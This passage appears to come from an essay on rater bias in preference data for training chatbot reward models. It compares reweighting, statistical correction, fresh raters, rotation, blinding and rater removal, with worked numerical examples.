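The method's gains depend on the detector's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias that the detector identified with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model did over 80 percentage points better than with a fixed β. For the four types on which the detector was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Each pair contained one biased and one unbiased answer, so identifying the biased answer also revealed the right one. In such pairs, weighting labels comes close to replacing people's choices with the detector's. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in using a language model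 to decide which preferences to trust.

An investment effect would be harder to detect. The smaller dataset includes the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue with something because of what they have already spent on it, but that error is visible in the answer. When a labeller picks her own chatbot's answer over an equally good one, neither answer contains a mistake for a detector to find, so the developer would have to base the weights on her work history.

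Suppose 750 of 1,000 labels come from invested raters, who choose their own system's answer 60% of the time when the two answers are equally good. The other 250 come from newcomers, who choose it 50% of the time. Overall, raters choose that system's answer in 57.5% of these comparisons. Giving the invested raters' labels a tenth of the weight cuts that share to 52.3%, but the 1,000 labels then provide only about as much information as 410 equally weighted ones. If all 1,000 labels came from invested raters, reducing every label's weight equally would leave the share at 60%.

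A developer who has measured the effect in a randomised experiment can also correct for it when training the reward model. If invested raters favour their own system by 0.4 in log-odds, the developer can add 0.4 to the difference in reward whenever those raters compare it with a rival, much as Katoch and colleagues allowed for GPT-4's affinity for OpenAI's models. The extra wins then don't inflate the system's estimated quality. This keeps the labels at full weight, but the correction will be wrong for raters whose work made them dislike the system and for any later project where the effect is different.

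### Fresh raters, rotation, blinding and removal

Most developers will probably want something simpler than a new statistical model. The common alternatives have different weaknesses:

| Remedy | What it should reduce | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh raters | Favour from earlier work | Expectations from advertising or reputation | Repeated recruitment and loss of experience |
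| Rotation between systems | Favour for one of those systems over another | Favour for all of them over an outside system | Less knowledge of each system |
| Blinding | Favour based on a system's name | Recognisable style and changed standards | Little beyond preparing the outputs |
| Removing raters | The influence of unusual raters | Bias shared by everyone who stays | Fewer labels and perhaps fewer good judges |

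Fresh raters suit simple tasks with clear answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) recruited three students who had no previous contact with the study and were not told its topic. Each made 3,600 judgments in about six hours, or one every six seconds, and received a $75 gift card. Their agreement was high. But after six hours they were no longer fresh, and few people could judge medical advice at that speed.

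A developer can also have fresh raters rescore a sample instead of replacing everyone. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) does something similar with automated judges. GPT-5.3 wrote and scored all the replies, and then a different language model, Qwen3.8-Max, rescored them. Qwen's scores were 0.1 to 0.5 points higher on average, but the main statistical conclusions were the same. This supports the study's comparisons, but it is weak evidence about whether GPT-5.3 favours its own writing over a rival's, because any boost it gave equally to all its replies would cancel out in those comparisons.

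Rotation can fail in much the same way. If raters spend a week on each of two chatbots and come to favour both by 0.4 points, comparisons between the two are fair, but both are rated too high relative to a third that the raters haven't worked on. The order also matters if the most recent work has the strongest effect, so half of the raters should start with each chatbot.

Removing raters is risky when most of them share the bias. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters with the highest or lowest 2.5% of severity estimates so that a project can retrain them. This rule flags about 5% of raters even if all of them are good. If 95 of 100 raters have worked on a chatbot and come to overrate it, the five who haven't will look unusually severe, and dropping them would remove the only evidence of the bias. Filtering by consistency changed some verdicts on harm in the PluriHarms data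 without showing which were right. Sending disagreements to a third rater doesn't help either if that rater has the same history.

A project can lose its experts when it brings in fresh raters or removes existing ones. Suppose that 20 of a chatbot's answers recommend a dangerous dose. A pharmacist who has worked on the chatbot for a year notices 16 of them but excuses two because she is fond of it, so she reports 14. A newcomer with no such fondness and no medical training notices and reports eight. If the newcomer replaced the pharmacist, the project would be rid of her bias but would miss six more dangerous answers.

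The best replacement would be a pharmacist who had worked on neither chatbot, but such people may be scarce and expensive. Alternatively, the invested pharmacist could list the errors in each answer, and raters with no history with either chatbot could use her list to choose between the answers. Her fondness could still affect which errors she listed, but another pharmacist could check the list against a reference book, which isn't possible with a score such as 4 out of 5.
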